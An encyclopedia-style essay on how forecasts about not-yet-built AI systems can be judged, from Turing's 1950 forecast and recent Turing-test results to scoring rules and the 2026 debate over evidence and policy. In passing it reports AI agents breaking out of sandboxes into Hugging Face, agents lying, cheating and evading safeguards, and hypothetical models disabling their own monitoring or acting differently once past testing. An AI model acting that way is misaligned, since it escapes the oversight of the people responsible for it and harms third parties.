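# Standards of evidence for forecasts about AI systems not yet built

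## What forecasts about unbuilt AI systems claim and how they can be tested

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often concern unbuilt systems, meaning systems that do not exist yet and have no detailed design. Researchers, companies and governments make decisions about research, investment and regulation before such systems exist, so they want to know what the systems will be able to do, how they will work internally, how they will behave and when they will arrive. Nobody can run or measure an unbuilt system, and people disagree about what should count as evidence in the meantime. Some would withhold judgement on behaviour until there is a design to examine. Others reason from general theory, extend measured trends, or collect the judgements of many forecasters under set rules. Still others would plan for a range of futures without putting a single probability on any of them.

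### Turing's forecast for the year 2000

The British mathematician Alan Turing made an early forecast of this kind, and it remains one of the easiest to check. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to decide which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make a computer with a memory of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. The 70 per cent figure is part of the event he predicted, and he gave no figure for his own confidence that the event would happen.

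Turing gave rough reasons for his numbers. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and supposed that only a small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. The Manchester computer of the day held about 165,000 digits, so his forecast assumed a machine with about 6,000 times as much storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that pace for fifty years might finish the programming if they threw nothing away.

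Turing specified a date, a machine size, a conversation length and an error rate, so other people could test his forecast without asking him what he had meant. He also forecast that by the end of the century educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He gave no comparable criteria for that change in opinion, and counting conversations would not settle whether it had happened.

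Turing did not say who the interrogators in his game should be or how many games they should play. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes at least three ways readers have scored it: some treat the 70 per cent figure as the pass mark, some ask whether the machine does better than chance, and some compare the machine's success with that of a man pretending to be a woman, as in Turing's original version of the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the test from the forecast. The test's time limit and percentage can be adjusted, but Turing fixed both for the forecast, which makes the forecast easier to score than the test.

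Turing's forecast had not come true by its date. In the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs, the entrants of the 1990s fell far short of his standard, and fairly unsubtle questions exposed all of them. A careless scorer could still have marked the forecast as true ahead of its date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a program called PC Therapist fooled half of its judges in 1991, and that in 2014 people announced that another program, Eugene Goostman, had passed after fooling 33 per cent. Both trials were too small to support any conclusion about an average interrogator.

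Large language models, which are AI systems that learn to produce text by training on huge quantities of it, have done better on the Turing test than earlier programs. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online game in which each interrogator talked to a single hidden partner. The best set-up of OpenAI's model GPT-4 passed in 49.7 per cent of games. In a controlled follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for real people and 22 per cent for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

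Turing's own format is probably harder for the machine, because the interrogator questions a person and a machine side by side and can compare them directly. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen 2026, first released in 2025) used this format for 1,023 five-minute games with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Some models received only background facts and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

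| Machine player | Undergraduates | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2 | 75.5 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45.4 | 64.7 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26.4 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7 | 42.1 |
| ELIZA | 18.3 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7 | 25.4 |

With the persona, both models exceeded Turing's 30 per cent threshold in both groups, and interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real people it played against. When Jones and Bergen extended the games to fifteen minutes, interrogators chose the newer GPT-5 over the human 59 per cent of the time. On this evidence, the capability came about twenty-five years later than Turing forecast. But the table also shows some weakness in the forecast. Without the persona, the same two models exceeded the threshold with online participants but not with students. ELIZA, which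 nobody would consider the kind of machine Turing hoped for, came within three points of the threshold in one group.

LLaMa-3.1-405B's success does not show whether the 10⁹ binary digits of memory in Turing's forecast would have been enough. The model has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), each of which usually takes up 8 or 16 binary digits, so it uses several thousand times that much memory. It is also disputed whether any machine has won the game. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science holds that no reported test has met Turing's conditions, and it notes that in 1952 he expected a pass in the unrestricted game to take at least a hundred years. His forecasts of fifty years and of at least a hundred, for nearly the same game, can both be reasonable if he had two standards of success in mind.

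### Kinds of claim

Turing's essay contains several other forecasts, and they need different evidence. He asked whether there are imaginable digital computers that would do well in the imitation game. To answer yes is to claim that some system could exist or do something (a possibility claim). One working machine is enough to prove such a claim. Refuting it takes an argument that every such machine must fail, because after any number of failures the next machine might still succeed.

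Turing also made a design claim about how people would build such a machine. He thought writing out an adult mind by hand would be too slow, so he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. One can test a design claim by looking at how the successful systems were built. Turing's has held up well, since the models that now pass his test learned most of what they do.

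A tendency claim states that most systems of some kind would behave in a certain way. Turing, for example, expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. A single machine, whether opaque or transparent, cannot settle such a claim. Testing it requires a sample and a rule for which machines belong in it. For unbuilt systems the sample may be empty, as it nearly was in 2008, when the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems of most designs would seek resources and protect themselves. People easily slide from "a system could do this" to "systems would do this", but an example that proves the first claim can provide almost no evidence for the second.

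Conditional forecasts state what follows if some condition is met. A standard example is the economist Robin Hanson's forecast that ordinary people will lose their jobs on a large scale if someone builds human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy. If nobody builds it, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. Date claims are the simplest to score, because scoring them is largely a matter of checking the date. Actual forecasts tend to combine several claims. Turing's main forecast combined a possibility, a design detail (the memory) and a date, and the three parts have turned out differently.

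### Types and methods of prediction

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, sorted the literature in a similar way. They counted as a prediction every falsifiable statement about future AI, meaning every statement that some observation could show to be false, and divided these into four types:

- Timelines and outcome predictions give dates for milestones, as Turing did.
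- Scenarios state what will follow if certain conditions hold. Hanson's forecast of unemployment is their example.
- Plans are claims that a particular course of action would reach a goal, for instance that scanning a human brain and simulating the scan would produce AI.
- Issues and metastatements concern problems with some or all approaches, or the field as a whole.

The last type includes both unqualified claims of impossibility and Omohundro's claim about what generic systems would do. A proof that would settle an impossibility claim has little bearing on Omohundro's.

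Armstrong and colleagues also listed six methods people use to make predictions. A causal model predicts an outcome from facts about what drives it, as when a physicist computes a trajectory from momentum and energy. A non-causal model extends a pattern without explaining it; the usual example is Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The outside view groups the new case with past ones and predicts that it will go as they did. The other three methods are philosophical argument, expert judgement, and non-expert judgement. Armstrong and colleagues count eminent people speaking outside their own field as non-experts.

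Most predictions mix these methods but show only one of them. For example, an expert might believe that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain power, and use Moore's law to predict when that will happen. The date looks like an extrapolation, but it depends on the expert's judgement that this much power is enough for AI.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for such hidden premises by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still have held. Moore's law does fairly well, since it is hard to think of a plausible recent history with a working technological civilisation and no such growth. Hanson's second model does worse. It treats past leaps in brain size, hunting, farming and industry as a series from which to estimate the date of the next leap, but a different climate, or less coal in Europe, could have greatly changed when the past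 leaps happened. The check cannot show that a model is true, and it depends on the checker's judgement of what could plausibly have happened.

### Drawing a prediction out of an argument that offers none

Some well-known arguments about AI appear to make no predictions. The philosopher John Searle published one in 1980. He imagined a program that converses in Chinese as well as a person does, and then imagined himself alone in a locked room, following the program's instructions on paper to produce suitable replies to messages in Chinese. Since Searle understands no Chinese, he concluded that nothing in the room understands it, and that a computer running the program would not understand it either. He granted that a machine might behave exactly like a human and still lack understanding, so no observation of a machine's performance could count against his argument.

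Armstrong and colleagues looked to the intuitions behind Searle's argument. Searle held that manipulating symbols is not enough to understand what they mean. The dominant approach to AI at the time relied on hand-written logic and symbols with suggestive names. SHRDLU, a program from the early 1970s, had words such as "red" and "block" in its vocabulary and could respond sensibly to an order to pick up a big red block, but it had no wider grasp of redness or blocks. If Searle was right, the builders of such programs were mistaking suggestive labels for understanding. Armstrong and colleagues extracted two predictions from this: that philosophical progress on the gap between symbols and meaning may help people design better AI, and that the hand-written symbolic approach would not succeed.

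The third prediction needs an extra premise. Suppose two teams race to pass the Turing test, one using standard programming and the other using brain-like components, and the teams are otherwise alike. On Searle's view, only the second team's machine might really understand. If understanding is also harder to fake than to have, the second team is more likely to win.

In 2014 the authors judged the first two predictions correct, because the field had moved away from symbolic programs, and the third too early to call. That verdict is generous, because the first prediction is only that progress "may help", which hardly any event could contradict, and the authors concede elsewhere in the paper that the decline of symbolic AI does not vindicate Searle. The third has since become harder to judge, because nobody wrote down beforehand what "brain-like" would cover. The models that pass the Turing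 test run on ordinary digital computers, which seems to favour the first team, but they are also neural networks, whose design borrows loosely from the brain, which seems to favour the second.

Testing a prediction extracted from an argument does not test the argument itself. Searle could reject all three predictions without weakening his argument, and the third rests on a premise that he never supplied. Extraction also tends to weaken a claim. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that a consistent formal system can express but cannot prove. From this, Armstrong and colleagues could extract only the prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. This weaker claim is testable and more likely to be true, but it rules out far fewer futures. Armstrong and colleagues warn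 against the temptation to stretch an opponent's argument until it is easy to refute or to narrow one's own until it is safe from refutation.

### Scoring a forecast

Resolution criteria are rules, fixed in advance, that decide whether a forecast came true, and they are meant to prevent the kind of trouble caused by "brain-like". For a forecast about the Turing test, they would cover who the interrogators are, how many games they play, what instructions the machine receives and what share of wins counts as a pass. They might also name a person to rule on disputes. Good criteria are tedious to write, and they can fail to match what the forecaster cares about, as ELIZA's near-pass suggests.

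When a forecaster gives probabilities for clear questions, other people can measure how good those probabilities are. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80 per cent chance, about four in five of them happen. Judging calibration requires many forecasts.

The Brier score measures accuracy on each forecast. If p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is (p − o)². Over N forecasts one takes the average:

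Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose two people forecast whether an AI system will pass each of five professional exams by the end of the year, and it passes four. The first person gave 80 per cent for every exam and scores (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16. The second gave 95 per cent for each of the four exams it passed and 40 per cent for the one it failed, and scores (4 × 0.0025 + 0.16) / 5 = 0.034. The first person was perfectly calibrated on this small set but did not distinguish the hard exam from the easy ones.

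Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. However, the score barely distinguishes between small probabilities when the event does not happen, which matters for forecasts of disaster. A forecaster who gave the event 1 per cent scores 0.0001, and one who gave it 1 in 10,000 scores 0.00000001. This difference is negligible next to the ordinary misses in anyone's record, although a government might act very differently on the two numbers.

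Turing's forecast can't be given a Brier score because he stated no probability. If he had given it a probability of 90 per cent, he would have scored 0.81, and at 60 per cent, 0.36. Neither score would be much evidence of his skill, because it would rest on a single forecast.

A forecaster can derive a probability from an inside view or an outside view. Turing's arithmetic about digits of program and sixty workers is an inside view, a forecast based on the workings of the case itself. A forecaster taking the outside view chooses a reference class, a set of comparable past cases, and asks how those turned out. Armstrong and colleagues note that there is evidence this improves accuracy in at least some fields, but forecasters rarely justify their choice of reference class. In 1950 one could have compared Turing's project with other large engineering projects, earlier attempts to mechanise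 a human skill, or open problems in mathematics. Each class suggests a different date, and the past cases do not show which class is right.

### How developers make current systems

Both views are complicated by the fact that developers of present-day AI do not write a system's behaviour line by line. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions to trillions of parameters. Developers choose its general structure, the training data and an objective. A training program then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far it falls short of the objective, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the shortfall.

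In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward from people or automatic graders. Users steer the finished model with a prompt, a written instruction that changes none of the parameters but can still change the model's behaviour a great deal. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, a prompt telling GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona raised the rate at which judges took it for the human from 36 to 73 per cent, with the two groups of participants combined.

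Developers can inspect all of a neural network's code and parameters, but theory seldom lets them predict what the network will do once trained. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a field that progresses mainly by experiment. Researchers have found dependable regularities. More computing power tends to improve performance, networks retrained on new data lose old skills, and language models reproduce stretches of their training text. But most of these regularities hold only in settings close to the ones where researchers found them, unlike the law of gravity, which applies to both a falling stone and the Moon. So even a full design of a future system, if it resembled today's, would specify a training procedure but leave much of the system's behaviour open.

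### No object to test

Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment. He died in 1954, decades before that could happen. Weather forecasters can adjust because they learn by the next evening whether it rained, but someone who forecasts an unbuilt AI system may see at most one forecast tested in their lifetime.

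Armstrong and colleagues connect this delay with the psychologist James Shanteau's finding that experts' performance depends largely on the nature of the task. Experts do well on repetitive, fairly predictable tasks that they can break into parts and get feedback on, but badly on unique tasks, judgements about behaviour, and tasks where feedback is slow or absent. AI forecasting has most of the features that make experts do badly. Armstrong and colleagues recommend breaking the problem into parts, building explicit models, and tying distant predictions to nearer ones that can be checked against events. Checking nearer predictions helps only to the extent that the same reasoning supports the distant ones. Being right about next year's chips does not show that a forecaster understands how a much later system would behave.

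Some forecasts are never resolved. The condition of a conditional forecast may never be met, and a claim that something is possible may still be true however many attempts fail. Warnings can also be hard to assess because they can change what happens. If developers change their methods in response to a warning about dangerous behaviour, and the behaviour doesn't appear, the record of what happened can't establish whether the warning was mistaken or helped prevent the behaviour.

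## The view that behaviour cannot be judged before a design exists

When an AI system doesn't exist yet and can't be tested, one response is to decline to judge it. The best-known defender of this position on AI risk is Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist. In June 2023 he told a press event in Paris that people were anxious about AI because they could not picture how a technology that doesn't exist yet could be safe. He compared this to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Taylor 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Nobody had invented turbojets yet, and engineers later made them very reliable.

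### The case for waiting

In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun compares AI to jet engines. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a jet engine to blow up, he argues, but designing a reliable one takes thermodynamics, mechanical engineering and decades of refinement. He thinks people who call future AI unsafe are only imagining failures, because there is no good design yet for a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than people. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* reports his view that debate about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) is premature until someone has a design for a system that can learn as well as a cat. In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI said it was urgent to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. LeCun replied that somebody first needed a hint of a design for a system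 smarter than a house cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*.

Andrew Ng, who helped start Google's deep learning research and then became chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in a 2015 interview (Splinter's *The case against killer robots*) that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. If people settle Mars, overpopulation there might be a deadly problem in a few hundred years, but nobody can do anything productive about it today. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes a shorter version from a conference, which compares worrying about killer robots with worrying about overpopulation on Mars but leaves out the reason. The omission matters because Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years,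 and his claim was that he didn't know how to work on the problem.

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton understood light but knew nothing of electricity, so he could not have guessed that the phone needs recharging, and he might have wondered whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks we are in a similar position with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means autonomous agents that operate in the world much as living beings do. When he doubted its dangers, people told him that he did not understand how powerful AGI would be. No observation could count against that reply, and he called such arguments faith-based. In a 2020 post on his website, Brooks applied the same reasoning to timing, arguing that we can't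 estimate how hard human-level intelligence will be to achieve because we don't know what the technology will look like.

This view is older than the three men's remarks. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up some lines of research as too dangerous, and MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines* published a reply arguing that people should first wait to find out whether the dangers were based on more than imagination.

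Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. How an AI system behaves depends on the details of its design.
2. Nobody knows those details for an unbuilt system.
3. Claims about its behaviour are therefore guesses.
4. Safety work based on guesses is wasted, so it should wait for a design.

LeCun comes closest to holding this view in full. Brooks mainly objects that the claims are guesses, and Ng that the work would be wasted.

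### What depends on the design

Aviation supports the argument only in part. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in service, began carrying passengers in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, and investigators traced the accidents to metal fatigue, with cracks spreading from the corners of openings in the pressurised cabin. Nobody could have predicted those cracks in 1930, when nobody had drawn the openings. But an engineer in 1930 could have said that a jet airliner would carry tonnes of fuel that might burn, that it would come down if its engines stopped, and that passengers at high altitude would need a supply of air. These facts follow from what an airliner is for. (The date is also unlucky for LeCun. The British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930.)

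AI systems also have both sorts of property. Which inputs will confuse a system, or whether it will pursue the same goal in unfamiliar conditions, probably depends on details that nobody can know in advance. Other properties depend mostly on the job people give the system and the access that comes with it. If a system can write working code and reach other computers, it is capable of breaking into them, whatever its internal workings. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun blamed leaky and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents. If he is right, someone could have warned of this failure years earlier without knowing how the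 agents worked inside.

That warning would have been a possibility claim. Tendency claims are harder to make without a design, yet LeCun makes them himself. He told TIME that the desire to dominate comes from the evolution of social, hierarchical species, and that orangutans are intelligent without it. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* quotes a post in which he wrote that AI systems would have to be specifically designed to take over and that people will obviously design them not to. Whether agents with very different goals would seek power anyway is a theoretical question, but LeCun's answer is also a claim about the behaviour of systems whose design nobody knows. He makes another such claim in TIME when he proposes building in fixed objectives that a system cannot violate, which he thinks is easier than people suppose because it resembles writing laws. If nobody can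 judge behaviour before a design exists, nobody can give reassurance either, and the view supports "we don't know" rather than the "zero concerns" that LeCun expressed in 2026.

The argument also assumes that behaviour can be judged once a design exists. That is roughly true of jet engines, because engineers can calculate a good deal from the drawings. But a neural network's design doesn't determine much of its behaviour, so waiting until that behaviour can be judged means waiting until the system exists. LeCun expects more capable AI to use a different architecture, whose behaviour might be easier to predict from its design. He may be right, but his expectation is also a forecast about an unbuilt system.

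How much of the design is unknown also matters, and this changes with time. In 2015 Ng thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Much has become clear since then. In 2026 Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, observed that people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without a human approving each step, and that all of these questions now have answers.

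Ng has also changed his comparison. In NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he compares AI to aeroplanes, which engineers learned to control fairly well by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, and says that AI is now in the middle of that process. He has not changed his mind about extinction, which he called "much more science fiction than science" in the NDTV piece of that title. But eleven years after his remark about Mars, he considers keeping AI systems under control important engineering work.

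### Guesses that could turn out false

Brooks's complaint is fair when a forecaster answers every objection by saying that a superintelligence would find a way, because such a forecast rules nothing out. Forecasters can fix this by setting limits on which tasks the imagined system can do, how well, with what access and at what cost. Turing's forecast had limits of this kind, so other people could check it even though he had no detailed design.

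Turing was forecasting performance. Behaviour is harder to specify, but not impossible. Someone could forecast that most models released in a given year will switch off their own monitoring in at least one trial in a hundred when developers run them as agents on a long programming task and give them the opportunity. Making this forecast requires no theory of how the models work, and a few weeks of testing could show it to be false. If a forecaster says only that AI will be dangerous, Brooks cannot test the claim.

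Brooks also wrote that "Nothing in the universe is without limit". He was criticizing people who treat AGI as magic, but his statement is also a claim about every possible design, made before any exists.

### Dangers that people must meet before they can observe them

Even a poor guess may be worth acting on if waiting for a better one would do too much harm. Brooks and LeCun both expect waiting to do little harm. Brooks thinks the world will have long experience with lesser machines before any superintelligence could threaten it: first annoying ones, then grumpy ones, then belligerent ones. LeCun says that if people realise a system is unsafe, they won't build it. His opponents worry that someone will switch on a slightly flawed superintelligence and lose control of it. LeCun has compared this to putting a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without a test flight, and says nobody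 would be so stupid.

TIME's editors added a note to this passage, pointing out that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety killed thousands of passengers. The process still worked because each crash did limited damage and engineers were still around to examine the wreckage. It would not work for a failure that does irreversible damage the first time, and it would work badly for a system that behaves well in tests and differently afterwards. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* says that how much warning there will be is probably the more important question for technical experts to debate, and the aircraft comparison assumes an answer to it.

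The Mars comparison does the same, since overpopulation would build up visibly over generations. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there.

Hindsight also influenced the choice of turbojets as an example. They come to mind because we know that engineers made them safe. We can't estimate how often new technologies turn out well by looking only at those that did. Asbestos and leaded petrol were once new too, and people used both for decades before governments acted on the harm.

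Events so far partly support Brooks. Planned Obsolescence, whose author worries a great deal about extinction, concedes that superintelligence is not arriving without warning, and points to thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. These are more or less the annoying machines that Brooks predicted. But a warning helps only if people agree on what it means. The Hugging Face attack drove much of the alarm about AI in the autumn of 2026, but LeCun and Ng saw it as an ordinary engineering fault. Both readings fit the incident, so it is doubtful that a gradual build-up of incidents would by itself settle the matter in time.

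### Distrust of long arguments from the armchair

A milder position, which is easier to defend, is that AI may be dangerous but long arguments for that conclusion deserve distrust when few of their steps have been checked against experience. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that we learn about cause and effect from experience and cannot deduce it from ideas alone. In his essay *Of Commerce*, he advised people deliberating over practical affairs not to connect too long a chain of consequences, because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expressed similar caution in its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, saying that even near-future systems were very hard to predict and that judging the safety of later ones in advance seemed harder still. The company nevertheless considered the evidence strong enough to prepare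 for serious danger, and it spread its research over several possibilities.

Simple arithmetic explains the distrust. If an argument has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right if the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Someone who finds each step convincing can easily end up much more confident than that.

The calculation has limits, though. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason when the argument fails:

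P(conclusion) = P(all steps hold) + P(some step fails) × P(conclusion if some step fails)

If the last term is 20 per cent, the total is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.2, or 48 per cent. Reassuring arguments are chains as well. LeCun's depends on developers recognising a dangerous system beforehand, on all of them then refraining from building it, and on the off switch he mentions working if they don't. An empiricist should discount his chain for the same reason as the alarming one. And a 35 per cent chance of catastrophe, or even a much smaller one, could be enough to act on, depending on the downsides of acting. Distrust of long chains is a good reason to give up near-certainty about what unbuilt systems will do, but it does not justify treating the danger as negligible.

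### The 2026 dispute over evidence

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a January 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took a harder line and objected to the growing number of claims that AGI was near. It used "evidence" as in "evidence-based policy", to mean studies that have withstood wide scrutiny and replication, as opposed to intuitions and anecdotes.

The post criticises three things, one of which is the use of stories in place of arguments. Its examples are *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and a parable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the parable, alchemists try to make gold even though the king will execute anyone who fails, along with the whole village. The author first took the gold to stand for godlike AI, an impossible goal, and the king for bankruptcy, but Yudkowsky and Soares meant the gold to be safe AI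 and the king to be the AI that kills everyone. A parable that fits both readings isn't evidence for either of them.

The post next attacks home-made forecasting models. It compares them with railway budgets in the author's city, where politicians for and against a project each adjust the passenger numbers until they get the total they want.

The author's last criticism is that people present evidence for one thing as evidence for another. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a programming task AI systems can complete. Software can check programming answers automatically, which makes it easier to train AI systems to program, and the author argues that rapid progress in programming does not establish progress elsewhere. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models, have the further weakness that developers can train models on similar tasks.

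One critic replied that the post cited only two blog posts against *AI 2027*, well short of its own standard of academic consensus. Another asked what neutral standard separates evidence from non-evidence. Many results that passed peer review later failed to replicate, and medical researchers rely on mice and cell cultures, which don't reproduce human disease exactly. Machine learning researchers invented benchmarks for their own purposes, not to argue that AGI is near. This critic considered METR's measurements and similar results weak evidence, but still evidence.

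The author largely accepted the point about peer review, saying that it removes the worst papers and that the real test is the criticism a study meets afterwards. The author later granted that a few rigorous studies provide some meagre evidence. After that, the disagreement was mostly about how much evidence is enough and what to do without it. The author preferred to spend money where the benefits were well established. The critic replied with the example of two shares, one that will very likely return 1 to 2 per cent and another that will very likely return 0 to 10 per cent. The second is much less certain but probably the better investment. A third participant objected that people who choose the best-looking of many uncertain options tend to choose one they have overestimated, so they should lower their uncertain estimates. The critic agreed, but pointed out that the uncertain option is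 sometimes still the better choice after that adjustment.

The complaint about mismatched evidence still holds, since a peer-reviewed measurement of programming skill is evidence only about programming skill. The complaint about stories is too broad, because a coherent scenario can draw attention to an overlooked possibility, though it can't show that the possibility is likely. The author's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence depends on which claims count as extraordinary. The author considers AGI the extraordinary claim, but someone impressed by recent progress might think it more extraordinary for progress to stop.

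### Evidence-based AI policy

In politics, the view that AI behaviour cannot be judged before a design exists becomes a demand for evidence before regulation. LeCun has compared regulating AI now to regulating aviation before modern aircraft existed. He and Ng also accuse leading AI companies of stoking fear so that regulators will block their competitors.

*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., *Science*, 2025) makes a more moderate case. It argues that policy should rest on scientific evidence and also help produce it, for instance by making companies more open about their safety practices and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith.

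Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They add that industries have demanded more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s. These precedents show that calls for better evidence can be a delaying tactic, but they have the same weakness as the turbojet example, because we remember them as cases where the danger was real. Ng's charge that companies exaggerate danger for profit is just as plausible, and neither accusation is evidence about whether the danger exists.

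Even honest science may be slow. Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court that refuses to hear rumours, even accurate ones, because the rule prevents worse mistakes. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, but scientists took about eighty more years to reach a consensus. The blog argues for keeping most of the strict rules, because looser ones would probably lead to vaccine bans sooner than to good AI regulation, but it also raises the concern that the strict rules are too slow for AI. METR's recent work illustrates the problem. Its randomised trial suggested that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down slightly. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, the experiment failed because participants left or changed what they worked on, fearing they would have to do their usual tasks without AI.

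The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on thin evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make the damage impossible to prevent. The Effective Altruism Forum post quotes this passage and objects to phrases such as "impending risk" when the report acknowledges how little evidence there is. The wording is slanted, but the dilemma doesn't depend on it, since both mistakes are possible even if the risk is small.

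Those arguing over standards of evidence agree more about what to do than their argument suggests. Casper and colleagues, like Bommasani and colleagues, want governments to start with rules that bring evidence to light. In the forum thread, the critic proposed independent audits of companies that train the largest models. The post's author supports research and several kinds of AI policy, and would prepare for hypothetical AI threats as part of general emergency planning, as Finland does for other crises. Such measures waste little if the fears prove groundless. But an audit can only examine a system that exists, and its findings will help with later systems only as far as those resemble the one audited.

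## The view that theory constrains systems before they are built

Engineers can sometimes work out what a machine could do before anyone builds it, because it will have to obey the same physical laws as every other machine. Some researchers hope to do the same for AI by deriving from general principles what future systems could do and, more ambitiously, how most of them would behave.

### Writing on the head of a pin

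In a December 1959 talk, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the American physicist Richard Feynman asked why people could not write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin (Feynman, 1960). A pinhead is about a sixteenth of an inch across. If its diameter were enlarged 25,000 times, its area would equal that of all the encyclopaedia's pages, so the writing has to shrink by a factor of 25,000. The finest dot the eye can make out in a printed picture is about 1/120 of an inch wide. After shrinking, it would still be about 80 ångströms (8 millionths of a millimetre) wide, or 32 atoms of an ordinary metal. Each dot would cover about 1,000 atoms, so there is enough room for the text.

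Reading the text would require no new inventions. Someone could press the raised metal letters into plastic, make a thin copy of the mould in silica and gold, and look at it through an electron microscope. Feynman had no established method for writing the text. He suggested a few and admitted he didn't know whether one of them would work, but his argument that there was enough room for the text did not depend on them. He was describing what people could do "if the laws are what we think", whereas anti-gravity would need the laws to be different.

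### Drexler's rules for machines nobody can build yet

The American engineer Eric Drexler later called this way of working out from known laws what future devices could do exploratory engineering. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering*, a design of this kind leads to an understanding of what some future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his example of early rocketry. At the start of the twentieth century nobody could build a large aerospace vehicle, but engineers understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. Those who studied the matter were confident that a multistage rocket could reach orbit.

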